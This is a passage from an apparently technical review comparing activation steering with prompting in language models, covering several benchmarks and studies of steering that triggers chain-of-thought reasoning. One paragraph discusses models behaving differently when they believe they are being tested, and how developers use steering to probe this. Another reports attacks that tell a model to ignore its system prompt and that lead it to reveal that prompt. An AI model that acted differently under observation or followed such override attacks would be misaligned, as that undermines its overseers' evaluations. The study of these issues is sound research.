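| Plain trained vector in *AXBENCH* | 0.072 | 0.024 | – | – |
| Same objective, random strengths | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| RePS vector | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |

For each of the two smaller models, these results come from the better layer. The 12B and 27B models had a different set of 100 concepts and could write longer answers, so their scores can't be compared with those of the smaller models. Most of the improvement came before RePS added its preference pairs. RePS beat prompting only on the 2B model, and only at one layer. At the other, it scored 0.606 and prompting scored 0.731. From 9B upwards, RePS scored about 83 percent as high as prompting at each size, so the gap neither closed nor clearly widened as models grew.

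Heyman and Vandeputte's Prompt Steering Replacement models, which set a separate steering strength for each token, outperformed prompting on the two Gemma 2 models.

### Better-chosen features

SAE steering also improved once researchers chose features by their effects. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguished features that detect something in the input from features that change the output. They multiplied each feature's direction by the unembedding matrix to find the 20 tokens it most favours. They then amplified the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measured how much more likely the model became to produce one of those tokens. The output score is

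$$S_{out} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary.

A feature in layer 8 that activates on the word "primary" had an output score of almost zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the last word it had read were "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81, and at a suitable strength the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. Few features scored high on both detecting and producing a concept.

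On *AXBENCH* with the 9B model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at the other. Prompting still scored higher, at about 1.07. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov describe a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their filtered scores with the original *AXBENCH* figures, which were lower than their own unfiltered scores. The filtered scores also leave out every concept whose feature scored below 0.1, so the filter doesn't help a user steer towards those concepts.

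The output-score filter may not carry over to other models. *From Input to Output* (2026) had a language model select features using descriptions of what activates each one and how it affects the output. On the 2B model, this selection did 30.5 percent better than the output-score filter, averaged over different numbers of features kept, but only 23.2 percent better than no filter, so the output-score filter must have done slightly worse than no filter. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several tasks that choosing features by how strongly they correlate with a behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. It suggests also including features whose directions resemble a probe's, since one concept is often split among several features.

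### From a general attitude to an exact word

Steering may suit some targets better than others. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested this with SteerEval, a benchmark that specifies each behaviour at three levels of detail. For example, the model should express high enthusiasm at the first level, should do so through celebratory emphasis at the second, and must include the word "hooray" at the third. Other targets concern personality and language use, and each domain has eight concepts per level.

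The researchers steered Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B at one layer, using five validation questions per concept to choose the steering strength. They computed the vectors from 70 pairs of answers. One prompting condition used only an instruction, and the other added three example pairs. GPT-4.1 mini scored concept, instruction-following and fluency from 0 to 4, and the three scores were again combined by harmonic mean. The table shows the results averaged over the three models and three domains.

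| Method | General aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Instruction | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Instruction with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference of means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Steering works about as well as a plain instruction for general aims, somewhat worse for manner, and far worse for exact wording. For most exact-wording targets, the best strength for the difference of means was 1, the lowest value chosen anywhere in the benchmark, and higher strengths only damaged the text.

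Even for general aims, steering doesn't match prompting in every subject. In an additional domain on styles of reasoning, where a general aim might be to reason deductively, RePS averaged 2.24 and a plain instruction averaged 3.26. These scores measure whether an answer sounds deductive, not whether its conclusion is right.

A fixed vector is badly suited to producing exact wording. To write "hooray" once, the model has to make the word likely at one point in the sentence and unlikely right after, but the vector adds the same shift at every token. An instruction keeps the word in the context, where attention heads can copy it when it fits.

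### Following an exact instruction

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) covers more practical tasks in five domains: instruction-following, tool use, mathematics, answer length and safety judgement. On Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the researchers compared prompting with CAA, probe weights, steering of selected attention heads, and two methods based on principal components. They also tested SAE features on Gemma.

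The instruction-following test has five rules that a program can check. The vector for "Answer in lowercase" was made from activations recorded just before the answer on 100 questions, each run with and without that sentence. Activations from that position worked best in Ye and colleagues' comparison. The steered model then answered 200 new questions without the instruction. An answer counted as a success only if it obeyed the rule and a judge found it coherent and adequate.

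| Rule | Qwen: prompt / best steering | Llama: prompt / best steering | Gemma: prompt / best steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lowercase | 97.5 / 89.5 | 90 / 82.5 | 88.5 / 89 |
| Exactly one sentence | 94 / 71 | 93 / 29 | 86 / 13 |
| No commas | 95 / 31 | 91 / 33 | 92.5 / 63.5 |
| End with a question | 94 / 15.5 | 89 / 3.5 | 89 / 6 |
| End with "Hope this helps!" | 97.5 / 0 | 91.5 / 0 | 93.5 / 0 |

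Averaged over the five rules, prompting succeeded 90 to 96 percent of the time, while the best single steering method on each model succeeded 28 to 39 percent of the time. Steering came close to prompting only on the lowercase rule, which is the only one that requires the same thing at every token. On the closing sentence rule, no steering method succeeded on any model in 200 attempts. Unsteered Qwen ended with a question 16 percent of the time, and every steering method lowered that rate.

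Steering selected attention heads did worst, probably because the test for choosing the 48 heads was too easy. With the instruction about the closing sentence, 650 of Qwen's 1,152 heads perfectly distinguished prompts that contained the instruction from prompts that didn't on the 40 validation examples, perhaps by detecting a few telltale words.

### Tools, length and safety

In the tool-use test, a model has to call a tool, ask for missing information, or explain that no suitable tool is available. For example, if the user says "Adjust the sound level", the model should ask what volume they want. Cai and colleagues steered the model towards the correct action each time, so the test measures whether steering can produce a given action, not whether the model can choose the right one.

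On Qwen, the best steering method took the right first action in 42.0 percent of cases, slightly above prompting's 40.5 percent. Prompting led clearly on the other two models, by 41.0 to 29.2 percent on Llama and 65.7 to 46.3 percent on Gemma. The user then supplied the missing volume or tool, and the model had to make the tool call. Prompting succeeded at both steps more often than the best steering method on all three models, by 24.5 to 18.3 percent on Qwen, 20.8 to 4.0 percent on Llama and 45.3 to 26.5 percent on Gemma. Part of the drop in steering's success may have occurred because the vector stayed on during the second step and kept pushing the model towards asking questions after the user had supplied what was missing.

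Steering did better than prompting in longer conversations where the tools actually ran, but nearly all the conversations failed with either method. Of 600 conversations, Qwen completed 50 with neither method, 57 with a prompt and 63 with the best steering vector. Llama completed 18, 28 and 42 respectively, and Gemma completed 3, 6 and 7.

The vectors for shortening answers came from 64 pairs of long and short solutions to mathematics problems. A prompt asking for brevity cut the reasoning by 42 percent on Qwen, 30 percent on Llama and 38 percent on Gemma, and lowered the number of correct answers out of 500 by 17 to 23. Steering hardly shortened the reasoning on Qwen or Gemma. On Llama the strongest vector cut it by 23 percent, but correct answers fell from 253 to 169.

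In the safety test, the model read a command that an AI agent was about to run, along with the task and earlier steps, and labelled it safe or unsafe. For example, one command counts the lines in a set of files, while another deletes some of those lines first. On Qwen, the unsteered model labelled 107 of 288 commands correctly, the prompted model 135, and the best steered model 139. Steering also did better than prompting on Gemma, with 68 of 133 correct compared with 65, but prompting did better on Llama, with 268 of 525 correct compared with 242 for steering.

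These scores are worse than they look. Labelling every command safe would have been correct for 187 of Qwen's 288. On Qwen and Gemma, all the methods labelled every command from a harmful task as unsafe, including harmless ones that only listed files or printed a refusal. Steering raised accuracy by making the model label fewer commands from ordinary tasks as unsafe, but it did not make the model any better at judging individual commands in harmful tasks.

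### Mathematics

For mathematics, Cai and colleagues made vectors by subtracting activations on the model's own solutions from activations on correct solutions by GPT-5.1. They used 160 problems from MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, to make the vectors and 60 to choose the settings. They tested the same vectors on the remaining 280 problems and on two competitions, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. The table shows how many problems the model solved with two of the better methods.

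| Model and test | Unsteered | Prompted | Principal component of paired differences | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 (280) | 228 | 222 | 232 | 236 |
| Qwen, AMC (40) | 24 | 23 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen, AIME (30) | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Llama, MATH500 (280) | 136 | 146 | 139 | 145 |
| Llama, AMC (40) | 10 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Llama, AIME (30) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma, MATH500 (280) | 141 | 134 | 139 | 143 |
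| Gemma, AMC (40) | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemma, AIME (30) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen's best AIME result, a rise from 10 to 26.67 percent, amounts to five more problems solved and comes from the best of five methods. The same vector solved no additional AMC problems. Llama solved four more AMC problems but one fewer on AIME. Qwen's gain of eight on the 280 MATH500 problems is modest evidence, because chance alone would move a score near 83 percent by about six problems either way. Still, prompting has the least to offer in this domain, since it lowered the MATH500 score on two of the three models.

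### Is the comparison fair?

A prompt that says "end with 'Hope this helps!'" gives the model the exact words, while the steered model has to get them from a single vector. The comparison is still fair for someone who only wants the sentence at the end, because they could write the instruction instead of steering. But the prompted model does have internal states that produce the sentence, spread over many tokens and layers. Steering's 0 percent result shows that one constant vector failed to reproduce those states, not that the model lacks them.

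The steering methods also had the advantage of more tuning. In the instruction-following test, Cai and colleagues tried up to 15 combinations of layer and strength for most methods and reported the best one on the same 200 questions, but they did no such search for the prompt. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply to *AXBENCH* arguing that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, also chooses the best of 20 strengths for each feature, with no equivalent setting to adjust for prompting. A fairer test would try several versions of both the steering method and the prompt, then score them on new questions.

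RealControlBench probably understates how well steering can work, because most of the methods it tests date from 2023 and it includes neither RePS nor Prompt Steering Replacement. In SteerEval, RePS scored ten times as high as the difference of means on exact wording, but less than half as high as an instruction. A newer method might therefore score above 0 percent on the closing sentence.

Language models also do much of the judging. Xu and colleagues compared their judge's scores with human ratings on 432 answers and found a correlation of 0.86. Agreement was closest on exact wording, so judge error is unlikely to explain the collapse there. RealControlBench uses Qwen3-8B both as a judge and as one of the models under test, but programs check most of the rules that produced the largest gaps.

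All the models in these benchmarks are open and have at most 27 billion parameters. The strongest current models are closed, so outsiders can prompt them but not change their activations. *AXBENCH* suggests that prompting benefits more than steering from a better model, while the RePS results suggest that the gap between the two stays roughly constant. Neither result is much evidence about far larger models.

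In theory, a vector could do at least as well as a prompt under certain conditions. Cai and colleagues consider small changes $\delta$ to one activation, of length at most $B$. Let $s_g$ be the gradient of the target score, which gives the direction where that score rises fastest, and let $P$ remove any part of a direction that would affect other qualities such as fluency. If a prompt's whole effect amounts to such a change, its gain is limited to

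$$s_g\cdot\delta \le B\,\lVert P s_g\rVert$$

and a steering vector of length $B$ along $Ps_g$ reaches that limit. Suppose $s_g = (3,4,0)$ and fluency depends only on the second coordinate. Then $Ps_g = (3,0,0)$, and the best change of length 1 that preserves fluency gains 3. Ignoring fluency would allow a gain of 5.

Real prompts and vectors don't meet these conditions. A prompt also changes the keys and values of other tokens, which the bound leaves out. The best vector varies with the context, but each vector in the benchmarks is used for every question.

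### What can steering do that a prompt can't?

A steering vector has a strength that one can set to any number. A prompt can ask for "slightly more enthusiasm", but nothing fixes how much that is. For small changes, the effect of strength is close to linear. If $g$ is the score for some behaviour, Cai and colleagues show that

$$g(h+\alpha v) - g(h) = \alpha\,(s_g\cdot v) + r, \qquad |r| \le \tfrac12 M\alpha^2\lVert v\rVert^2$$

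where $M$ limits how sharply the score curves. Doubling the strength doubles the intended effect and quadruples the possible error, so fine control is most predictable at low strengths. In SteerEval, the dial was also less reliable for specific targets than for general ones.

Steering also adds no text to the context that a user can tell the model to ignore. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* tried to suppress behaviours such as following a formatting rule while users told the models to ignore their system prompt. On a scale from 0 to 2, a system prompt scored 0.427 on the 12B model and 0.275 on the 27B model, while a RePS vector scored 0.870 and 0.734. The larger model was better at following instructions, including users' instructions to ignore the system prompt.

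Steering's advantage over prompting is specific to attacks. When requests only invited the unwanted concept, prompting suppressed it better than the vectors at every model size. Even under attack, the vector did worse than the system prompt at one of the two layers on the two smaller models. Against another attack, which fills the prompt with examples of the forbidden behaviour, repeating the system prompt after the user's message worked about as well as steering on the 12B model. But the model was then prone to reveal the system prompt, which cannot happen with a vector.

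Saving computation is a weaker reason to steer than many papers suggest. According to *On representation steering*, a steering prompt of up to 400 tokens adds well under 1 percent to the computation once the context reaches a few thousand tokens. A 100-token prompt accounts for about 2.5 percent of the stored keys and values in a 4,096-token context. A steering vector needs much less, but someone has to make it, store it and build it into the software that runs the model.

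A model's developers have the access to its activations that steering requires, and they can use steering to study the model's behaviour rather than control it. For example, they may want to know how the model behaves when it doesn't treat its situation as a test. Telling it "this is not a test" may have the opposite effect. Weakening a direction that represents being tested avoids this problem because it adds no text to the prompt. The result is informative only if the direction represents what the developers think it does, and if an equally large change in a random direction doesn't affect the behaviour just as much.

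Anthropic has publicly steered its own models. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* cites Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge regardless of the subject, as an example of drastic steering. Wu and colleagues also cite a 2024 Anthropic study on steering with features to reduce social bias. Large models may also need different methods. *Improved Representation Steering* reports that BiPO, an earlier method that trains vectors on preferences, became less effective on models of the size that companies deploy.

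## Can an internal change start reasoning without a prompt that asks for it?

In the benchmarks so far, steering mostly changed what a model wrote about, how it sounded, or which rule it followed. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) prompted models for the answer alone and tried to produce the effect of a chain-of-thought prompt by activating a few SAE features. For Llama 3.1 8B, this closed most of the gap between direct and chain-of-thought prompting on a set of mathematics problems. The steered model still writes out its steps, so the experiments are about how written reasoning starts and don't test whether a model can reason silently.

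### Finding the features

He and colleagues took 1,000 training questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and ran each one with two prompts. For Llama, the direct prompt asks for the answer "without explanations". The chain-of-thought prompt says to think step by step and lists three steps: analyse the information, deduce intermediate conclusions, and finalise the answer. An SAE at one middle-to-late layer converted the activation at the first generation step, where the model computes the first token of its answer, into feature values. For each feature $k$, they subtracted the average value under the direct prompt from the average under the chain-of-thought prompt:

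$$\Delta z_k = \mu_k(\text{chain-of-thought}) - \mu_k(\text{direct})$$

He and colleagues kept the features with the largest differences in either direction. But the two prompts also differ in their system message and required closing sentence, so a large difference could be unrelated to reasoning. They therefore steered each candidate feature separately under the direct prompt, using held-out training questions, and selected those with a consistently positive effect.

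The intervention raises a feature's value $a_k$ before the SAE applies its non-linear function:

$$\tilde a_k = a_k + \alpha\,\overline{|a_k|}$$

where $\overline{|a_k|}$ is the average size of that value. Suppose a feature is off, with $a_k=-1$ and an average size of 0.5. At $\alpha = 15$, the strength used for Llama 3.1 8B, the new value is $-1 + 7.5 = 6.5$, and the feature turns on. Multiplying its activation would have left it at zero. As in clamping with error correction, only the change goes into the model, not the SAE's reconstruction error.

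He and colleagues steered only the first generation step and decoded the rest of the answer normally. They steered one feature in each Llama model, five in each Qwen3 model and ten in each Gemma 3 model. For each model, they used the same features, layer and strength on every benchmark.

### How much accuracy does steering recover?

The table shows the percentage of GSM8K test problems each model solved, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets.

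| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 (17) | 73.3 (83) | 79.3 (234) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7 (12) | 88.8 (53) | 96.1 (268) |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7.9 (14) | 60.6 (357) | 59.7 (400) |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5 (32) | 60.0 (141) | 61.1 (421) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4 (6) | 74.0 (243) | 78.1 (193) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2 (5) | 70.9 (101) | 92.7 (181) |

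Steering closed 89 percent of the gap between the two prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and 85 percent for the 70B model. It worked least well on Gemma 3 12B, where it closed 71 percent and left the model 22 points behind chain-of-thought prompting. The steered 12B model solved fewer problems than the steered 4B model.

When the prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning, steering added almost five points for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, but at most 1.4 points for the other four models. He et al. suggest that a trigger adds little once the model is already reasoning.

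Most steered answers were much shorter than the chain-of-thought answers, but part of the difference probably comes from the prompts. The steered model's prompt still includes an instruction not to explain, while the chain-of-thought prompt requires three steps and a fixed closing sentence. A prompt requesting brief reasoning would be a better comparison for length.

The same features also had some effect on other tasks. He and colleagues tested them on a three-object logical deduction task from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The table gives accuracy with direct prompting, steered direct prompting and chain-of-thought prompting, in that order.

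| Model | Logical deduction | GPQA | Tokens per chain-of-thought answer on GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8 / 61.6 / 77.2 | 28.7 / 28.2 / 20.7 | 423 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.0 / 93.6 / 100 | 41.9 / 44.9 / 19.7 | 495 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 39.6 / 66.4 / 82.8 | 26.7 / 24.7 / 15.6 | 508 |
| Qwen3 4B | 83.2 / 88.4 / 98.8 | 32.8 / 27.7 / 18.8 | 510 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.6 / 65.6 / 50.0 | 30.8 / 21.7 / 26.2 | 291 |
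| Gemma 3 12B | 86.4 / 95.6 / 95.2 | 32.3 / 33.3 / 24.4 | 404 |

Steering helped five of the six models on logical deduction. It matched chain-of-thought prompting on Gemma 3 12B but closed only 41 percent of the gap on Llama 3.1 8B. A feature chosen using arithmetic problems therefore transfers to a different kind of problem, though its effect is often weaker.

### Were the long answers cut off?

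He and colleagues infer that GPQA scores didn't improve because the questions don't strongly require multi-step reasoning, since chain-of-thought prompting doesn't consistently help there either. But guessing among four options would score 25 percent, and chain-of-thought prompting scored below that on five of the six models. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 41.9 percent to 19.7 percent when it wrote out its steps.

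The answer lengths suggest instead that generation stopped at 512 tokens. The Qwen models averaged 508 and 510 tokens, with standard deviations of only 18 and 12, and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 495 with a standard deviation of 41. The appendix lists no limit, and the limit on logical deduction must have been higher, since Qwen3 0.6B averaged 537 tokens there. An answer cut off before its conclusion normally earns no credit, so a model can score worse than guessing.

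Another experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to write long reasoning, produced more than 3,500 tokens per question on GPQA. It scored 34.3 percent with direct prompting, 41.4 percent with steering and 42.9 percent with chain-of-thought prompting. Reasoning helped on GPQA here, and steering started it. Because this is a different model, the strongest check would be to rerun the other six models with room for longer outputs.

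If a limit cut off the answers, the GPQA scores understate how well chain-of-thought prompting works and can't show that steering matches it. The same problem may affect the Qwen models on GSM8K, where their chain-of-thought answers averaged 400 and 421 tokens with standard deviations of about 100. The main result for Llama 3.1 8B is much less likely to be affected, because its GSM8K answers averaged only 234 tokens.

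On GPQA, steering often failed to start reasoning. Gemma 3 12B's steered answers averaged 18 tokens, and its score rose by one point. When He and colleagues steered models under the direct prompt, every gain of more than five points came with answers at least four times as long on average, so these results give no sign of silent reasoning.

### Controls

He and colleagues also steered randomly chosen active features from the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Over ten runs, accuracy on GSM8K averaged 26.1 percent, barely above the 24.5 percent without steering, and answers averaged 29 tokens. It is therefore very unlikely that an arbitrary change to the activations would start reasoning.

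He and colleagues also compared the SAE features with a dense vector, the difference of means between the two prompts at the last prompt token. They added it at the same layer and step in three models. It did much worse than the features and in some cases failed entirely, which they attribute to the vector mixing reasoning with formatting and verbosity. But they had chosen the features by testing each candidate's effect, while they tuned only the strength of the dense vector. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov also found that selecting SAE features by their effects improved steering considerably, so selection may explain part of the gap.

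He and colleagues also tested whether the features depend on the wording of the chain-of-thought prompt. One test used a fake step-by-step prompt, and they conclude that the features are not tied to particular wording patterns or to verbosity. Prompts such as "Think carefully before answering" and "Explain how you get the answer" also activated Llama 3.1 8B's feature, sometimes more than the chain-of-thought prompt did. However, all of these alternatives, like the chain-of-thought prompt, included an instruction to finish with "Therefore, the answer is", and the direct prompt did not. The feature might therefore respond partly to the required format. Adding that instruction to the direct prompt would test this.

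In the most striking control, He et al. did the reverse and suppressed 25 features while the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3 4B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from its usual 61.1 percent to 12.1 percent. The researchers take this as evidence that the features play a causal role in reasoning.

They did not suppress random features for comparison, though, and removing any 25 active features might do similar damage. The missing control is more important because Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, compared patching the top-ranked SAE features with patching random ones and found that useful information from chain-of-thought prompting was widely distributed among the features.

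Suppression also seems to have disrupted the model's reasoning without preventing it from starting. If suppression had switched the reasoning off, the model should have given short answers and scored about 34.5 percent, as it does with direct prompting. But the suppressed model scored far lower and wrote 479 tokens per answer, more than the usual 421. Some of the longer answers may have run into the token limit.

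### What does the feature trigger?

He and colleagues looked at the first token of Llama 3.1 8B's answer in one GSM8K example. Without steering, the most likely tokens were numbers and symbols such as "16" and "$". With steering, the most likely token was "Let", a common opening for an explanation. After "Let", the model will probably go on to write out its steps.

The timing experiments fit this account. Steering the single feature worked at the first step, but its effect dropped sharply at the second and soon almost disappeared. Steering ten features also worked best at the start, but the effect declined more gradually. A directly prompted model may finish its answer in about three tokens, so there is soon little left to redirect.

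It is less clear that the model uses this feature when an ordinary prompt asks it to reason. On 200 GSM8K questions, He and colleagues recorded the feature's highest value during the first 20 tokens. This peak averaged 0.10 with the chain-of-thought prompt and 0.01 with the direct prompt. Its correlation with prompt type was statistically significant but only 0.14, so prompt type accounts for only about 2 percent of its variation.

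The feature's standard deviation under the chain-of-thought prompt was 0.41. If the feature had the same value whenever it was active, these figures would put it at about 1.8 in 6 percent of the answers and at zero in the rest. The real distribution may be less extreme, but the model seems to write out its reasoning most of the time with this feature barely active. The feature is enough to start written reasoning in many cases, but that is probably not how the model usually starts it. The feature's value also had almost no correlation with whether the answer was correct.

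The first version of the paper, from January 2026, was titled *Reasoning Beyond Chain-of-Thought: A Latent Computational Mode in Large Language Models*. The new title mentions only triggering chain-of-thought, which fits the evidence better. He et al. also say they don't claim to have isolated a reasoning mechanism.

### A feature for reasoning or a feature for its vocabulary

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features selected this way represent reasoning or only the words that accompany it. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated written reasoning from ordinary web text. For each feature, they then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate it into the web text. This activated between 45 and 90 percent of the features, depending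 on the combination.

For each of the 248 features that passed the first test, a language model wrote ordinary text meant to activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning meant to leave it inactive. It succeeded at both often enough that Ma and colleagues classified none of the features as genuine reasoning features. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out".

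Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this. They write an activation during reasoning as

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is random variation spread over many other directions, which stands for all the ways of writing the same reasoning. The sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$ shrinks every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. Suppose $a=b=1$, $\lambda=1$, and $g$ spreads over 100 directions. The cue keeps a value of 0.5. Each of the other coefficients has a typical size of only 0.1, so almost all of them become zero, although together they are as large as the cue. The model is deliberately simple, and it shows why an SAE might favour cues rather than proving that a particular feature is one.

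Steering a feature for "wait" could make a model write that word and then recheck its work, even if the feature represents only the word. Llama 3.1 8B's feature may work similarly, by making the model write "Let". Ma and colleagues did not test that intervention, and their strict definition excludes features that combine a verbal cue with some aspect of reasoning.

Ma and colleagues ran a small steering test on Gemma 3 12B. None of the three features they tested improved accuracy on either of two hard benchmarks, and two of them lowered the GPQA score from 37.9 percent to 13.6 and 20.2 percent. This is compatible with He and colleagues' results, because Ma and colleagues chose the features by how well they separated texts, not by their effect on answers. The unsteered model's score of 26.7 percent on competition mathematics also suggests that it was already writing out its reasoning.

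### Starting reasoning by changing the first word

Changing only how a model chooses its first token can also start written reasoning, without directly changing any activation. Ordinary greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) describes CoT-decoding, which tries each of the ten most likely first tokens and continues greedily from each, giving ten answers to the same question.

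One problem is to find the total price of 16 glasses at 5 dollars each, when every second glass costs 60 percent of that. Google's PaLM 2 Large answered 60 dollars with greedy decoding. When it started with "We", its tenth most likely first token, it wrote out the calculation and reached the correct answer, 64 dollars.

The method then has to find the good answer among the ten. Wang and Zhou noticed that models are usually more certain of a final answer when they have written out the steps. They measured this by

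$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(p_t^{1} - p_t^{2}\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the final answer, and $p_t^1$ and $p_t^2$ are the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at position $t$. In the example, $\Delta$ was 0.029 for the greedy answer and 0.994 for the one with the calculation. Among the first 100 GSM8K questions, the answer with the highest $\Delta$ contained written reasoning 88 percent of the time.

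| Method on GSM8K | Mistral 7B | PaLM 2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Most common of ten sampled answers | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| CoT-decoding | 25.1 | 63.2 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt without examples | 17.5 | 75.1 |

Random sampling helped little because the models were so likely to start with an answer that few samples began differently. CoT-decoding did better than the prompt on Mistral but worse on PaLM, and it has to generate ten answers instead of one. Combining the prompt with CoT-decoding and adding up $\Delta$ over matching answers reached 48.4 percent on Mistral and 87.0 percent on PaLM.

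CoT-decoding works best when a problem needs only one or two steps. When PaLM had to track whether a coin showed heads or tails, the method raised its accuracy from 70 to 94 percent for two possible flips, but only from 48 to 55 percent for four. In harder cases, the model could start to simulate the flips but easily lost track of the coin.

Some more recent methods change activations, and others change decoding. Wang, Ma and Xu, in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, criticise linear steering as rigid and unconstrained, and instead use gradients to optimise the hidden states of models without specialised reasoning training. *DoubtLess* (2026) changes decoding, but its purpose is to shorten the reasoning of models that already write it.

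Wang and Zhou worked mostly with models without instruction training and gave them only the question. He et al. steered instruction-trained models while telling them not to explain. Wang and Zhou found that instruction training moves most reasoning paths into a model's first few choices, so steering may partly cancel the instruction not to explain. Testing a third prompt that doesn't mention explanations would help measure how much.

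A simpler way to test the role of the first word would be to keep the direct prompt, apply no steering, and make Llama 3.1 8B begin its answer with "Let". If accuracy came close to 73.3 percent, the word would account for most of the feature's effect. If accuracy stayed much lower, the altered activations would have to contribute something beyond the word.

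## Does steering add reasoning ability or call up what the model already has?

A base model has learned only to predict text. A thinking model is a base model with further training in writing long reasoning before it answers. It solves many more mathematics problems than the base model, and researchers disagree about why. The extra training might teach the model new ways of reasoning, or it might teach the model when to use ones it already had. Steering can test this because it leaves the base model's weights unchanged. If a few added vectors make the base model nearly as good as the thinking model, then the ability was probably already in the base model, unless the vectors or whatever controls them supplied it.

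Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, argue that the base model already has most of the ability. They try to rebuild the difference between the base model and the thinking model from interpretable parts: vectors that each produce one reasoning behaviour, and a classifier that determines when to use each vector. The conference summary of the paper's 2026 version calls this approach constructive model diffing.

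### Building a hybrid model

Venhoff and colleagues first sorted the thinking model's reasoning into behaviours. They collected its answers to 12,102 exam-style questions, averaged the activations over each sentence, and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the averages. The SAE had only 5 to 50 features, with at most three active per sentence, so its groups were broad. A language model then named each group from examples. The groups for one model include "Performing Calculations", "Problem Decomposition" and "Generating Candidate Answers". Between 10 and 20 groups described most models reasonably well.

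To check that the groups were stable, they trained one SAE five times from different random starts. On average, 93 percent of features matched between runs, meaning their cosine similarity was above 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). But they also report that directions within a single SAE usually had similarities near 1 to each other. If so, even unrelated features could count as matches. This matters little for the hybrid, which needs a useful way to sort the places where the two models differ but doesn't need to find the model's true units of reasoning.

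The second step is to train one vector per behaviour. In the 2026 version, the base model reads solutions that the thinking model wrote, and training uses the tokens where the base model's first choice would have been different. The SAE assigns each of these tokens to a behaviour $c$. The activation at position $p$ then becomes

$$h_p' = h_p + \alpha(h_p, c)\, v_c$$

where $v_c$ is the vector for that behaviour. A small network computes the strength $\alpha$, which is never negative, from the base model's own activation. Training adjusts the vectors and this network to make the thinking model's token more likely, and gives every behaviour equal weight. The 9,794 training questions include 5,000 from the MATH collection of competition problems, but none from MATH500, the test set.

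Finally, the base model writes a solution while the thinking model processes the same text. When the two models predict different next tokens, the SAE uses the thinking model's activation to select a behaviour, and the hybrid adds the corresponding vector to the base model. The thinking model therefore determines when to steer and which vector to use, but the base model produces every token.

One test problem asks for the largest value of $|a|+|b|+|c|$ if $|ax^2+bx+c|\le 1$ for all $x$ between 0 and 1. The base model alone got it wrong. The hybrid first arrived at 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried $a=8$, $b=-8$, $c=1$, and reached the correct answer, 17. It was steered at about 12 percent of tokens, toward six different behaviours in all.

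### How much of the gap does the hybrid close?

Venhoff and colleagues measure success by the gap recovered:

$$G = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{hybrid}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{base}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{thinking}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{base}}}$$

On GSM8K, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5 percent, the thinking model Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scored 97.2 percent, and the hybrid scored 95.5 percent:

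$$G = \frac{95.5 - 69.5}{97.2 - 69.5} = \frac{26.0}{27.7} \approx 0.94$$

The measure fails when the thinking model is no better than the base model. In one pair from the 2025 version, the base model scored 83.8 percent and both the thinking model and the hybrid scored 80.8 percent. Steering therefore lowered the score by three percentage points. The formula still gives a perfect 1 for this pair, but Venhoff and colleagues list the result as 0.

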